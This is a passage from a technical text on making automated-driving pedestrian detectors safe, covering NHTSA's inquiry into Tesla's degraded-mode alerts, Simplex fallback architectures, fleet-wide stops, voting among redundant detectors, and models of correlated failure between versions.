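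In one request, NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons and safety studies for a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A manufacturer might soften an alert because most alarms are false and drivers have stopped paying attention, which the base-rate example makes plausible, but the change could equally be a mistake that leaves drivers unaware of real degradation. NHTSA also asked what Tesla had changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected how often the system missed real hazards.

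In April 2025 Tesla also announced "direct photon counting", a change to the camera input that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If this works as described, it reduces the need for a warning in low sun. It is less likely to help in thick fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

Drivers' expectations affect a handover too. The letter quotes public posts by Tesla, including one that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether they match what the system can do. A driver who believes such a post has less reason to watch the road in conditions where the car may need help.

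Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them, including those on the crash data, driver alerts and false braking, to 23 September. The investigation was still open then, and the agency had not concluded that the cars have a defect.

Outside engineers cannot check much of the evidence. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response secret permanently, saying competitors could use them. A follow-up response in 2025 has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). The public therefore does not know the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates, and cannot calculate them from nine crashes without also knowing how many times the system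 handled poor visibility correctly.

### The Simplex architecture

A fallback is easier to trust if engineers can prove that it works. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed for control systems, pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor tracks the system's state and switches to the simple controller when the system approaches an unsafe region. The complex controller may then contain errors, as long as the monitor switches in time and the simple controller can still recover from that point.

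Salay and Czarnecki adapted the idea to classifiers. A trained model classifies objects when its confidence is high, and a conservative rule takes over when it is low. In their example, if the detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the rule classifies the object as a pedestrian if it is less than 8 feet tall. The car then drives more cautiously around it, since people move less predictably than objects that only follow physical laws.

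This necessary condition accepts all pedestrians, but also many bins, bollards and bushes. Salay and Czarnecki consider it unrealistic to always treat these objects as pedestrians. Applying the condition only when confidence is low limits the unnecessary caution. This is also more efficient than assuming that every doubtful object is a pedestrian, because the condition still rules out lorries and lamp posts.

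The weak point is the switch that triggers the rule. If the detector classifies a person in a wheelchair as background with 99% confidence, the rule never runs. If the detector produces no candidate box, the rule has nothing to measure. Like the alternate in a recovery block, the rule can correct only the misses that trigger it. An error in the estimated distance could also make a tall adult on a kerb appear taller than 8 feet, so a developer would probably set a higher threshold.

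A developer can avoid relying on the model's confidence by running the conservative channel all the time. Perception Simplex does this with a lidar-based detector that uses geometry and no trained model. It guarantees detection of an obstacle of height y at distance x if:

y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm. With illustrative values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the lidar would be certain to detect an object half a metre tall at up to 30 metres. Under the earlier assumptions about reaction and braking, the car could then travel at up to 54 km/h. For a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, the guaranteed distance falls to 10 metres and the maximum speed to 28 km/h. SMIRK's requirements don't cover a person lying down, but this method can, by limiting the car's speed.

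If the lidar detector finds a critical obstacle that the learned system has missed, the safety layer overrides the learned system and stops the car. Because the override is triggered by a contradiction between the two channels, it works however confident the learned system is. However, the car also brakes frequently for objects that are not in its way, such as a vehicle parked in the next lane.

### Synergistic Simplex

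*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this unnecessary braking by letting the two layers exchange information. When the learned system proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the violated constraint, such as the position of a missed obstacle, and the learned system generates a new plan. If the new plan passes the check, the car follows it and may steer round the obstacle. Otherwise the safety layer brakes.

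They prove that this procedure always chooses an action that satisfies the safety constraints. The proof assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action, that the car starts in a state from which a safe action exists, and that each safe action leads to another such state. It also assumes that the safety layer operates only under conditions for which its developers verified it.

The safety layer also uses the learned system's lane boundaries to judge which obstacles matter. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores those farther away. Designers normally keep unverified outputs out of a safety layer, so Bansal and colleagues derive a condition for allowing them, which is that the function supplying the information must be independent of the one the safety layer protects. If the learned obstacle detector fails and the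 lane detector works, the probability that the obstacle error causes a system failure remains zero, as in Perception Simplex.

If both fail, neither design gives a guarantee. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error leads to a system failure, f₂ the same probability for an obstacle error, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. The probability of a system failure is then:

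- Perception Simplex: f₁
- Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃
- No safety layer: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

With f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5, these come to 50%, 70% and 90%. Sharing the lane information therefore reduces unnecessary braking but somewhat weakens protection in the worst case.

How often the worst case occurs depends on what "independent" means. Bansal and colleagues call two functions independent if neither feeds data into the other. Lane and obstacle detection can still use the same camera image, and in the driving model Bansal and colleagues tested, both outputs come from the same camera and lidar data. Low sun could hide the lane markings and the pedestrian at once. Their proof is valid but does not cover this shared cause of failure, which is among the most likely reasons for the car to need a fallback.

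For pedestrians, the assumptions that matter more are that the sensors work and obstacles are static. Bansal and colleagues note that the guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, as on a motorway with separated carriageways, because the gap grows. It would cover a person standing or lying in the lane, but Bansal and colleagues leave open the case of crossing obstacles, which includes a person who steps off the kerb in front of the car.

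The main simulator experiments used stationary obstacles on traffic-free roads in clear daylight. Lidar measurements came twice a second, so a car at 54 km/h would travel 7.5 metres between them. The driving model could not accept constraints from the safety layer, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning in a different simulator with another planner. They have not yet tested both directions of communication in one vehicle system.

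### When a whole fleet stops at once

In Perception Simplex and many other designs, the final fallback is to stop the car. A stopped car cannot run into a pedestrian, but it can block an ambulance, force people to walk round it into traffic or get hit from behind. One stopped car is usually a small obstruction. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 stops independently once in 10,000 hours of driving, the fleet has one stop every ten hours on average. But a fog bank or a faulty update could stop hundreds of cars within minutes, because they run the same software with the same thresholds.

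On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers, and many traffic lights went dark. Driverless Waymo taxis stopped at intersections and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that some cars had to wait.

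The cars correctly detected that the lights were dark, but their fallback was weak because it relied on a shared pool of remote operators. Suppose 40 operators each take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 80 a minute. If 400 cars send requests within the same minute, the last one waits about five minutes, possibly in the middle of an intersection. A test with a single car would not reveal this delay.

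The designer of the pedestrian detector should therefore check each degraded mode with many cars in it at once. Driving slowly needs no remote help and keeps the road open, so it is often a better response to fog than stopping, as long as the remaining sensors can support it. If the car has to stop, it should first try to leave intersections, railway crossings and tunnels, so it must keep enough perception in reserve to drive the last few hundred metres. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively.

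## Redundant classifiers and how to combine their votes

Slowing down limits the harm when a detector misses a pedestrian, but a second detector running at the same time may find the person. This redundancy helps only if the detectors make different mistakes and the voter combines their outputs in a way that suits the hazard.

### Comparing two versions and voting among three

The simplest approach is to run two versions of the classifier and compare their outputs. Suppose each is wrong 1% of the time about whether someone is in the car's path, and their errors are independent. They then disagree in about 2% of cases (2 × 0.01 × 0.99), and both are wrong in 0.01%. The comparison exposes nearly all errors but cannot show which version is right, so the developer has to decide in advance how the car responds to a disagreement.

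A third version makes a majority decision possible. Two-out-of-three voting fails if exactly two versions are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. The sum is:

3p² − 2p³

With an error rate p of 1%, the vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time, or 34 times less often than a single version. With 7%, the miss rate that SMIRK's requirements allow, the vote is wrong 1.4% of the time, or five times less often. At 50%, voting doesn't change the error rate, and above that it increases it. These figures assume independent errors, but real detectors tend to make errors on the same images.

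The voting rule also determines which kind of error becomes rarer. Suppose each version misses 1% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, again independently:

| The car brakes if a person is reported by | Missed pedestrians | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The only version | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two versions | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two versions | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three versions | 0.03% | 0.03% |
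| Any of three versions | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

Two-out-of-three voting is the only rule here that reduces both kinds of error. The voter has no backup, so a fault in it can make all the versions useless at once. But a majority vote on yes-or-no answers is simple enough for engineers to specify and verify completely.

### Averaging the scores

A majority vote ignores how confident each version is. Soft voting averages the scores and compares the result with a threshold. If three versions give a possible pedestrian scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, and the threshold is 0.5, a majority vote rejects the pedestrian by two to one, but soft voting accepts them because the average is 0.62. With scores of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, a majority vote accepts the pedestrian and soft voting rejects them, because the average is 0.38. Soft voting therefore depends on calibrated scores, since one confidently wrong version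 can override two correct ones, which can't happen under a majority vote.

*When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues, 2020) averaged the models' scores with the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root, and found it slightly more accurate than the ordinary mean for classifying images. In a pedestrian detector, however, the geometric mean can let a single very low score outweigh two versions that found the person. If the scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.60. The geometric mean, rescaled so that "pedestrian" and "background" add up to one, is 0.48, which makes "background" the more likely class.

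### Pairing a learned version with a programmed one

One of the channels can be ordinary software. Salay and Czarnecki describe a safety envelope, in which developers replace the safety requirement with a stricter one that they can specify completely. For example, "do not hit a pedestrian" becomes "do not hit any object", and a programmed component that distinguishes objects from empty space enforces the new requirement. Only this component has a safety function. The learned detector runs alongside it and improves the driving within the envelope, for instance by giving people more room than bins. Perception Simplex follows a similar principle with its geometry-only lidar detector.

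Salay and Czarnecki state the aim as guaranteed safety with a zero error rate. The guarantee holds only while the programmed component meets its specification and its sensor returns usable data. A lidar that cannot detect a person through dense spray will not trigger even a carefully written rule.

An envelope can also be too tight. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that simple output limits can restrict a learned component until it only reproduces the limiter's behaviour, leaving no reason to use it. It adds that limits on the output alone rarely suit a system with inertia. For example, a car at 54 km/h needs about 30 metres to stop under the earlier assumptions, so the envelope has to limit its speed well before it gets close to an obstacle.

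Salay and Czarnecki's gated architecture puts a programmed classifier and a learned model in series. The programmed classifier first decides the cases that the partial specification covers. It could, for example, reject an object three metres tall. All other cases go to the learned model, which the developer can choose to train on those cases alone.

The gate removes mainly easy cases, which limits how much it can reduce errors. Suppose a model is wrong in 1% of the easiest two-fifths of cases and 11% of the rest, or 7% overall. If a gate takes over the easy cases and is wrong in 0.1% of them, the total error rate falls only to 6.6%. A gated classifier also gives no second opinion, because only one part decides each case. If the gate wrongly rejects an image of a person, the learned model never receives it.

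### Sources of diversity

Learned versions can differ in their models and training data, and the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 also lists separate teams, labelling rules, problem formulations, hardware and sensors. Each can be expected to vary some errors and leave others shared:

| Difference between versions | Errors it may vary | Errors likely to remain shared |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Misses caused by how a network handles size, pose or partly hidden people | Gaps and wrong labels in the training data |
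| Training data | Misses of people or scenes that only one data set lacks | Misses of cases that are rare everywhere |
| Labelling rules | Confusion over who counts as a pedestrian, such as someone pushing a bicycle | Misses in images with too little information |
| Problem formulation | Misses of unusual people, if one version looks for any solid object | Failures of a shared sensor |
| Team | Bugs and mistaken assumptions | Flaws in public data sets and tools that both teams use |
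| Sensor | Failures in darkness, glare or fog | Failures in conditions that impair both sensors, such as heavy snow |
| Hardware | Flipped bits and processor defects | Everything the trained model gets wrong |

Two teams may share more than they realise, for example if both start from the same pretrained network. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) took copies of a partly trained small text model, continued training each one separately, and compared their disagreement with that of models trained separately from the beginning. Their fitted curve implies that copies that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement. The loss may differ in size for image networks, but a developer who wants diverse detectors should ask where each team's starting weights came from.

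Redundant classifiers differ more when they use different sensors than when they only use different networks, provided the sensors' signals stay separate. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate encoders for camera and lidar that feed one shared internal representation, so that one sensor can compensate for the other. The paper compares these encoders to the independent subsystems of ISO 26262. Its implementation, however, converts the lidar data into a depth image aligned with the camera's view and processes the combined data in one network. A flaw in that network or an error in the alignment therefore affects the data from both sensors. The paper reports no experiments and leaves verifying independence to future work.

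### Ensembles for accuracy and channels for independence

Machine-learning engineers have long combined models into ensembles to raise average accuracy. In bagging, each model trains on a random sample drawn with replacement from the same data set, so the sample omits about 37% of the examples and repeats others. In boosting, the models train one after another, each focusing on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong.

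Bagging and boosting fall short of the redundancy a safety case needs, although Salay and Czarnecki list both as forms of redundancy for ML components. Bagged models share one data set and one set of labelling rules. Each model in a boosted ensemble may be poor by itself because it is meant to correct its predecessors, whereas each channel in an ASIL decomposition must satisfy the safety requirement alone. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 describes N-version programming as training several models independently so that they are unlikely to fail on the same cases, and lists combining weak classifiers into a strong one as a separate method.

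High average accuracy and protection against one model's mistakes can call for opposite designs. Kondratyuk and colleagues used an automated search to find two or three different architectures that would work well together. Once fully trained, these mixed sets were no better than single models of about the same speed, and several copies of the best architecture gave the highest accuracy. Bagging, which trains each model on a different random sample of the data, may not help either. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, cite several studies in which it harmed ensembles of deep networks, although it nearly always helps simpler models. A team that selects models by average accuracy may therefore end up with near-copies, which are the least useful when one of them misses a person.

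### Matching boxes before voting

Classifiers that label a whole image answer the same question, so a voter can compare their answers directly. Detectors each return a list of boxes, and the voter first has to work out which boxes refer to the same object. As *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (2026) explains, the more advanced fusion methods pool the boxes as if one detector had produced them all and group those that overlap by more than a fixed threshold. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

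IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by at least one of them

Small boxes around the same object can easily fail to match. Suppose two versions both find a pedestrian 24 metres away and draw boxes 30 pixels wide and 75 high, but one box lies 11 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes overlap in a strip 19 pixels wide and together span a width of 41 pixels, so the IoU is 19/41, or 0.46. With a threshold of 0.5, the voter treats them as two objects with one vote each, and a majority rule discards both, although both versions detected the pedestrian correctly. For a person five times closer, the same 11-pixel shift gives an IoU of 0.86.

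The voter can also make the opposite mistake and merge two people into one. This may happen when one person stands partly behind another and their boxes are 8 pixels apart, which gives an IoU of 0.58. The car still brakes, but it can no longer predict where each person will walk. If the voter groups only boxes of the same class, and one version reports a pedestrian where another reports a cyclist, neither report gets a second vote. For emergency braking, a developer could group boxes by position alone and decide the class afterwards.

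Once the boxes are in groups, the voter can apply one of three rules to the N versions:

- Affirmative voting keeps every group, even if only one version contributed a box. It favours false positives and loses the fewest pedestrians.
- Consensus voting keeps groups with boxes from at least N/2 versions. It balances the two errors.
- Unanimous voting keeps only groups with a box from every version. It favours misses and removes the most false positives.

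Consensus voting keeps a detection if at least half the versions produce a box for it, so two boxes are enough when there are four versions. When there are only two versions, one box is enough, which makes consensus voting the same as affirmative voting.

When averaging scores, designers must decide how to count versions that don't detect an object. If one version reports a person with a score of 0.9 and two others report nothing, the average is 0.9 over the versions that responded but 0.3 over all three. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) averages over all detectors, so that the score reflects how far they agree and isn't high for an object that only a few of them found. In a car, this also acts as an implicit voting rule, because with three versions and a threshold of 0.5, a single version can never trigger the brakes.

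### Coverage and certainty

A score calculated after voting mixes the quality of the versions with the effect of the rule. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, define two measures that need no voting rule. For each image they list every real object and every false detection by any version. A version is right about an item if it reports a real object or leaves out a false one. Averaged over all images:

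- Coverage is the share of items that at least one version gets right.
- Certainty is the share of items that all versions get right.

An image contains four pedestrians and a post. Version A finds persons 1, 2 and 3 but also reports the post as a person. Version B finds only persons 1 and 2. At least one version is right about every object except person 4, so coverage is 4/5. Persons 1 and 2 are the only objects both versions get right, so certainty is 2/5.

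Nagao and Machida show that the reliability of the voted output lies between certainty and coverage. An actual voter may not reach the upper limit. In the example, affirmative voting keeps person 3 but also the post, while unanimous voting rejects both. Each method is right about three of the five items. To get four right, the voter would have to use version A's output for person 3 and version B's for the post. Coverage therefore describes what an ideal voter could achieve, and a safety case should not quote it as the system's performance.

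### A simulator test with seven detectors

Nagao and Machida tested these measures in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They mounted five cameras on a car in one virtual town and recorded 2,000 images from each. In the first experiment they gave the centre camera's images to YOLOv8n, a small, fast detector, and then added RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD in that order. They measured accuracy after voting as mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false boxes.

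| Measure | One model | Two models | Three models | Four models | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.806 | 0.904 | 0.932 | 0.950 | 0.956 |
| Certainty | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.628 |
| mAP with affirmative voting | 0.522 | 0.580 | 0.584 | 0.588 | 0.563 |
| mAP with consensus voting | 0.522 | 0.580 | 0.560 | 0.609 | 0.559 |
| mAP with unanimous voting | 0.522 | 0.521 | 0.481 | 0.493 | 0.410 |

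As models were added, the share of items that none of them got right fell from 19.4% to 4.4%, and the second model alone halved it. Certainty fell with each addition, since every new model is another that can be wrong. Accuracy peaked at four models under affirmative and consensus voting, but under unanimous voting it never exceeded that of the single detector.

The peak at four models does not show that four is the right number in general. The fifth model, SSD, was the weakest, with an mAP of 0.427 alone, and adding it raised the consensus requirement from two boxes out of four to three out of five. Adding the models in a different order might have moved the peak.

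The gain from voting is smaller when compared with the best single detector, RetinaNet, which reached 0.588 alone. Four models reached the same score with affirmative voting and 0.609 with consensus voting. Nagao and Machida later added two more YOLO versions and tested all 35 sets of three, the best of which reached 0.593. By this measure, choosing a better single detector would have given most of the improvement over YOLOv8n.

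In the second experiment, YOLOv8n processed images from one to five cameras, mounted up to 0.6 metres either side of the centre. Coverage rose to 0.903, but mAP fell from 0.522 to 0.387 with affirmative voting and to 0.308 with unanimous voting. Nagao and Machida attribute the side cameras' poor scores to objects that appear displaced or hidden in their views.

Moving a camera 0.3 metres to the side shifts a person half a metre wide by 60% of their width in the image, whatever their distance. The IoU with the centre camera's box is then 0.4/1.6, or 0.25, well below the threshold of 0.5. If nothing corrects for the shift, the voter treats one correctly detected person as two separate objects. The fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence against extra cameras, but a good reason to convert detections to positions on the road before matching them.

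Combinations of different architectures generally covered more errors than combinations of models from the same family. The three YOLO versions together had a coverage of 0.869, less than the 0.929 of two unrelated models, FCOS and SSD. The best set of three, RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD, reached 0.947. But SSD and YOLOv5n, which also have different architectures, had the lowest coverage of all 21 pairs, at 0.842. Every pair that included FCOS reached at least 0.913, so some of the apparent benefit of diversity may come from including FCOS.

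Nagao and Machida suggest choosing as the third version the candidate with the lowest certainty when paired with each existing model, because its correct answers differ most from theirs. When the existing models are FCOS and SSD, this rule selects RT-DETR, which raises coverage to 0.947, over YOLOv11n, which would raise it to 0.941. A candidate can also have low certainty because it is bad. A detector that is always wrong has a certainty of zero with every partner and adds no coverage, so the rule is suitable only for models that are good enough alone.

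These results come from simulated images and include all labelled objects, not only pedestrians. A team could repeat the calculation for pedestrians alone, using its own recordings. It could also count misses and false boxes separately, since coverage weights them equally.

### Weighting votes by safety

Some models should count for more in the vote than others. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) based each model's weight on how dangerous its mistakes are. They scored every possible confusion between two signs as 0 (harmless), 1 (minor) or 10 (severe). Reading a 30 km/h limit as 80 is severe, while mistaking one crossing sign for another is harmless. A model's risk is its average score per image, and its weight is inversely proportional to that risk.

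They trained three networks on German traffic signs, used half of the 12,630 test images to set the weights, and evaluated the system on the other half:

| System | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 | 155 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 | 62 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Average of scores | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
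| Safety-weighted average of scores | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

The majority vote was less accurate than the best single model, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. The comparison is slightly unfair to the majority vote, because Gao and colleagues used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest network, when all three gave different answers. A car could instead treat such a case as "sign unknown" and keep to the lower speed.

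The safety-weighted average did best, but the difference was six severe errors in 6,315 images. When Gao and colleagues split the test images again, EfficientNetB0 made 16 severe errors and the weighted average made 14. The weighted average did better both times, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

Weights can also remove redundancy without anyone noticing. EfficientNetB0 received a weight of 0.573, more than the other two together, so its label always wins if the versions vote with labels instead of scores. In the second test, the weighted label vote had the same accuracy and error counts as EfficientNetB0 alone. A developer who uses weights should check that no version holds more than half of the total.

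For the pedestrian detector, the severity could depend on distance and speed, so that missing a person 10 metres ahead counts far more than missing one 80 metres away. The weights would still be averages across conditions, and the version that is best overall may be the worst at night. A team with enough data could therefore set separate weights for different conditions.

### One larger model for the same cost

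Three detectors need about three times the computing power of one. A developer could use that computing power to run a single larger detector instead, and the published comparisons differ on which option is more accurate.

In image classification, ensembles have worked well when the networks are large. Kondratyuk and colleagues found that two EfficientNet-B3 networks were more accurate than one larger B4 and needed fewer operations, but ensembles of the much smaller B0 fell far short of B1 for the same amount of computation. Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in *Wisdom of Committees*. Two B5 networks matched the accuracy of one B7 with 20.5 billion operations per image instead of 37 billion, but single models were better when little computing power was available. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging removes random variation between models, which causes most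 of the errors in large networks, while small networks mostly share the same limits.

Wang and colleagues also tested cascades, in which a second network runs only if the first is not confident. One cascade matched B7's accuracy with 5.4 times fewer operations on average. This saving is of little use in a safety function, which has to reserve time for every network, as with a recovery block.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, examined two other advantages claimed for ensembles: better estimates of uncertainty and better performance on unfamiliar images. Single models of similar accuracy had both. One wider network improved on largely the same images as an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks. The finding also held for ensembles of different architectures. The study matched models by accuracy, so it does not show which option needs less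 computation.

Dern and colleagues prove that, for a simplified kind of network with more adjustable features than training examples, an infinitely large ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. Finite ensembles come close to a single model with the same total number of parameters. The proof assumes that all members train on the same data and differ only in their random features.

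In the newest comparison, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested pairs and triples of language models against single models with the same total number of parameters or the same training compute. Most ensembles predicted text less well than the single model, though the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. On specialised material such as chess games and music, some ensembles overtook the single model.

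A detector that has to run many times a second on a car's computer is closer to the small end of these comparisons, where the single larger model tends to perform better. If the versions would share the same camera, data and labels, the objection to the extra computation is therefore strong, and a developer should test one larger detector before building three small ones.

The objection is much weaker for channels built to fail independently. None of these studies measured what happens when a processor fails, a faulty update corrupts the weights, or dirt covers the lens. Unlike a larger network on the same camera, a lidar channel on a second processor can protect against all three, even if it adds nothing to average accuracy on clear images.

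## Correlated failures and how much protection redundancy leaves

In the 1980s, software engineers found that separately written programs often failed on the same inputs, although they had expected the programs to fail independently. Their experiments and models also apply to perception, with trained networks in place of written programs.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared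 the results with those of a trusted reference program.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent at the 99% confidence level.

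The programmers had made the same mistakes without any contact with each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and shared failures occurred across the two universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

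The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of professional experience. Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. They concluded that redundancy may deliver less reliability than a calculation that assumes independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

### Hard scenes

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already presented a model that explains such results. Of all the versions that teams could build for a task, θ(x) is the share that fail on input x. For a pedestrian detector, θ(x) might be close to zero for an adult in daylight and high for a child half hidden by a parked car at dusk.

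If two teams work without any contact, both of their versions fail in scene x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all scenes gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single version, and Var(θ) is the variance of θ across scenes. The first term is the rate at which versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is positive unless all scenes are equally hard, so even versions built by completely separate teams fail together more often than that.

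For example, suppose each version fails 40% of the time in the hardest 2% of scenes and 0.2% of the time in the rest:

- One version fails in 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.002, or about 1.0% of scenes.
- Two versions fail together in 0.02 × 0.4² + 0.98 × 0.002², or about 0.32%.
- In a hard scene, at least two of three versions fail with probability 3 × 0.4² − 2 × 0.4³, or 35.2%. Two-out-of-three voting therefore fails in 0.02 × 0.352, or about 0.70% of scenes, and the easy scenes raise this to 0.71%.

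| Event | If failures were independent | With 2% hard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Two versions fail together | 0.01% | 0.32% |
| At least two of three versions fail | 0.03% | 0.71% |
| Three versions fail together | 0.0001% | 0.13% |

In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain the effect by noting that when one version fails, the input is probably difficult, so the other version is more likely to fail too. In the example, 80% of a version's failures come from hard scenes, so when one version fails, the other also fails in about 32% of cases, compared with 1% if failures were independent.

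Correlated failures weaken some voting rules more than others. If either of two versions can trigger the brakes, the second version still cuts misses to about a third. Two-out-of-three voting cuts them only from 1.0% to 0.71%. A third version that can brake on its own cuts misses to 0.13% but adds its own false alarms.

Adding versions to a majority vote lowers its failure rate only slowly when the versions tend to fail on the same inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a version fails on 0.02% of inputs on average, and no input defeats more than 10% of versions. A majority vote would need 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough.

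Adding voters can raise the failure rate if most versions fail in the hard scenes. If each version in the example fails in 60% of them instead of 40%, one version fails in 1.40% of all scenes. A majority vote fails in 1.30% with three versions, 1.37% with five and 1.42% with seven, and approaches 2% as the number grows. Eckhardt and Lee showed that this limit is the share of inputs on which more than half of all versions fail, plus half the share on which exactly half fail.

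The model describes an average over all pairs that teams might build, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues say that developers can rarely estimate θ for ordinary software, because they would need many separately written programs. Estimating it is easier for a detector, because a team can train 20 networks and count how many miss each pedestrian in the test data. The result applies only to that team's data and methods, but it shows which scenes are hard for its networks.

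### Methods that find different scenes hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams build by different methods. A camera network and a lidar detector, for instance, may find different scenes hard. Each method then has its own function, θ_A or θ_B, and both versions fail in scene x with probability θ_A(x) · θ_B(x). The average over all scenes becomes:

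P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if scenes that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike the variance, it can also be negative, so two versions could in theory fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose the camera and the lidar each find 2% of scenes hard, with the same failure rates as before. The result depends on how many of these scenes coincide:

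| Share of the camera's hard scenes that are also hard for the lidar | Both fail |
|---|---|
| All | 0.32% |
| Half | 0.16% |
| One in ten | 0.035% |
| One in fifty, as chance would give | 0.010% |
| None | 0.004% |

Even when nine-tenths of the hard scenes differ, the two sensors fail together 3.5 times as often as independent sensors would. A developer who relies on different sensors should therefore look for the few conditions that are hard for both, such as dense spray or heavy snow, rather than only show that most of their difficulties differ.

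Littlewood and Miller also looked for the best way to distribute different methods among versions. They found a best way for certain systems in which a single working version is enough. For two-out-of-three voting, they found no simple rule that avoids assumptions nobody can check in practice.

### The beta factor

Hardware engineers usually represent common-cause failures with a beta factor, β, which is the share of a channel's failures that affect all channels at once. If each channel fails with probability p, then:

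P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 1% and β at 5%, both channels fail in about 0.06% of cases, six times the rate expected if they failed independently. Engineers estimate β from the conditions the channels share, such as a power supply, a housing or a maintenance crew. These conditions change little while the equipment is in service, so a single value of β can be reasonably accurate.

For detectors, β depends on the mix of scenes. If the share of hard scenes in the earlier example varies with the season, β varies too:

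| Conditions | Hard scenes | One version fails | Both fail | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry summer | 0.2% | 0.28% | 0.03% | 11% |
| Yearly average | 2% | 1.0% | 0.32% | 32% |
| Bad winter month | 10% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 37% |

An engineer who measured β in summer and applied it to the winter failure rate would predict that both versions fail in 0.61% of scenes, but the true figure would be 1.6%.

A β that fits two versions may also be wrong for three. The simplest beta model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. With β at 32%, it predicts that two-out-of-three voting fails in 0.33% of scenes, less than half of the actual 0.71%. It leaves out partial failures, in which any two of the three versions fail in a hard scene while the third still works. Refined models adjust β for the number of channels, but they still need a value for each kind of condition.

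Eckhardt and Lee raised a similar objection to an earlier software model that used a single correlation factor. They doubted that one number could represent a probability that varies from input to input.

### How often learned models err together

The usual measure for learned models is the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if two models always err together. For two models with the same error rate p, it gives the rate of joint errors directly:

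P(both fail) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

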